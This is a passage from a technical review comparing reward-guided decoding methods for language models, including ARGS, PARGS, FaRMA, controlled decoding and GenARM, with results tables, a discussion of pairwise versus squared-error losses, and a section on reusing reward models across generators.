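| Qwen3-1.7B, HEx-PHI | −6.47 | −3.51 | 12.99 | 16.25 |
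| Qwen3-1.7B, AlpacaEval | 1.81 | −9.57 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, HEx-PHI | −21.17 | −17.34 | −6.37 | −3.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AlpacaEval | −17.96 | −18.05 | −12.43 | −8.52 |

Both squared-error models beat ARGS in every row. Part of the aggregate model's lead over the per-token model may be due to stronger steering. The aggregate model's scores vary more within a response, and if they also differ more between candidate tokens, the same β of 1 changes the probabilities more. Tuning β separately for each model would show how much of the lead remains.

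Hu and colleagues also usually got the best results by steering only the 20% to 80% of tokens where the language model was most uncertain, rather than every token. They suggest that noise in the prefix scores is one reason.

### Results that point in opposite directions

The two papers by Rashid and colleagues favor pairwise training over squared error. In both, the task was to summarize Reddit posts, and a separate reward model for finished responses scored 100 summaries per method. The reward scales differ between the two columns:

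| Method | Loss | GPT-2 Large (2024) | Llama-3.2-1B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | none | −0.11 | 0.98 |
| Controlled decoding | squared error at every prefix | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| ARGS | pairwise, finished responses | 1.57 | 1.46 |
| PARGS | pairwise, at every length | 2.36 | 1.56 |
| FaRMA | pairwise, with the maximum constraint | not tested | 2.05 |
| PPO | trains the language model | 2.41 | 2.05 |

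The standard errors lie between 0.14 and 0.33. In 2024, PARGS nearly matched PPO and beat ARGS by 0.79, and GPT-4 preferred its summaries to those of ARGS 73% of the time. In that year's dialogue test, however, PARGS scored −0.88, little better than ARGS at −0.97. With Llama in 2025, PARGS led ARGS by only 0.10, well within the margin of error. FaRMA's lead over ARGS on summaries is more convincing, at 0.59, or about 2.7 standard errors. In a dialogue test with 50 responses per method, FaRMA scored 1.80, PARGS 1.63, ARGS 1.41 and CARDS 1.92, though CARDS took four times as long as FaRMA.

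Settings can matter as much as the method. In a separate test of PARGS on summaries, mean reward rose from −0.02 at β = 0.5 to 3.88 at β = 1.5, with ten candidates in both cases. The 3.88 is well above the 2.36 in the main comparison, although the paper appears to list the same β and number of candidates for both results. If β was not tuned as carefully for the competing methods, tuning it further could change the rankings.

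The direct conflict concerns ARGS. In the tests by Rashid and colleagues, it beat a squared-error model trained on prefixes, while in those by Hu and colleagues, it lost to two such models. But the loss is only one of several differences between the experiments:

- **Training text.** Controlled decoding learned from the language model's own responses. Hu and colleagues used about 117,000 existing responses, many of them written by other and often stronger language models.
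- **Labels.** Their labels came from an 8-billion-parameter reward model of the same series as the one that graded the results. The reward models that ARGS used for steering also belong to that series, but have only 1 or 1.7 billion parameters.
- **Way of steering.** Rashid and colleagues used controlled decoding token by token, although it had worked better with blocks in the original experiments on helpfulness.
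- **Weight of the reward.** The mean over many endings varies less than the rewards themselves, so a β that suits ARGS may be too low for controlled decoding.

Hu and colleagues' Llama results come closest to isolating the effect of training on prefixes. Their squared-error models started from the same pairwise reward model that ARGS used, so the gain came from the further training. But that training also used new texts and a larger model's labels, which may have contributed as much as the loss. Since ARGS never trains on prefixes, the comparison doesn't show whether a pairwise loss at every prefix would have done as well as squared error.

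No published experiment appears to train reward models with both losses on the same prefixes and labels and then use them for token-by-token steering. The nearest evidence comes from scoring the steps of mathematical solutions, where Zhang and colleagues tested both squared error and a ranking loss. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) compares cross-entropy, squared error and ranking, with two sources of step labels. Ranking was best at finding errors on ProcessBench when the labels came from sampled continuations, but this advantage did not extend to broader tests. The paper attributes its method's gains mainly to better labels, not to the loss.

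An experiment could compare the two losses on matched data. *o1-Coder* (2024), a paper on code generation, describes how one search tree can supply both kinds of data. Each step's estimated value can be used for pointwise training, and pairs of steps that follow the same prefix can be used for pairwise training. For text, one could sample several endings after each candidate token, score them, and train one model on the mean scores and another on which candidate had the higher mean. If the second model compared only candidates that share a prefix, its scores could shift by an arbitrary constant for each prefix. These constants would cancel in token-by-token decoding, where the candidates at each step share a prefix.

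### Reusing a reward model with another language model

Mean and soft values depend on what the language model would write next, so in principle they change with the language model. Rashid and colleagues conclude that controlled decoding needs new samples and new training for each language model. But Mudgal and colleagues trained a prefix scorer for PaLM 2-XXS and used it without retraining to choose blocks for two other models, PaLM 2-XS on helpfulness and harmlessness and PaLM 2-S on length. It performed about as well as best-of-N in both cases. All three models belong to one family and may continue a given prefix in similar ways, so a scorer might not transfer to an unrelated model.

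PARGS, FaRMA, GenARM and the two losses of Hu and colleagues all train a scorer on a fixed collection of texts, so training doesn't require the language model that the scorer will steer. A developer can therefore use a trained scorer with a new language model, but the scores are no better suited to the new model's continuations than to the old one's. Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter GenARM model to guide a 70-billion-parameter language model from the same family. This guidance closed more than 70% of the gap between the unsteered model and a version trained with direct preference optimization. Hu and colleagues used 4-billion-parameter scorers for language models of 8 and 14 billion parameters.

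| Method | What training needs from the language model | What a new language model requires |
|---|---|---|
| PARGS | nothing | conversion of text if the tokens differ |
| FaRMA, GenARM | nothing | the same vocabulary, or a mapping between tokens |
| Controlled decoding | sampled responses or next-token probabilities | retraining in principle, though transfer within one family worked |
| Per-token and aggregate losses | nothing | conversion of text if the tokens differ |

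The vocabulary matters for FaRMA and GenARM because they output one number per token. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work around this in *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models*, which uses a GenARM-style model to guide descriptions of images. Their program turns the reward model's most probable tokens back into text, splits that text into the language model's tokens, and carries the probabilities over. The resulting probabilities are only approximate when one token becomes several. They used a reward model of about 1.5 billion parameters with language models of up to 27.5 billion. Their training pairs came from a language model's own answers, so the data can tie a reward model to a particular language model even when the loss does not.

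A reward model that takes the generator's internal vectors as input is much harder to reuse with another generator. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, attach a small scoring network to a frozen model that recommends items on the video platform Kuaishou. This saves computation because the scorer uses vectors the generator has already produced. But replacing the generator would mean training the scorer again, since the new generator would produce different vectors.
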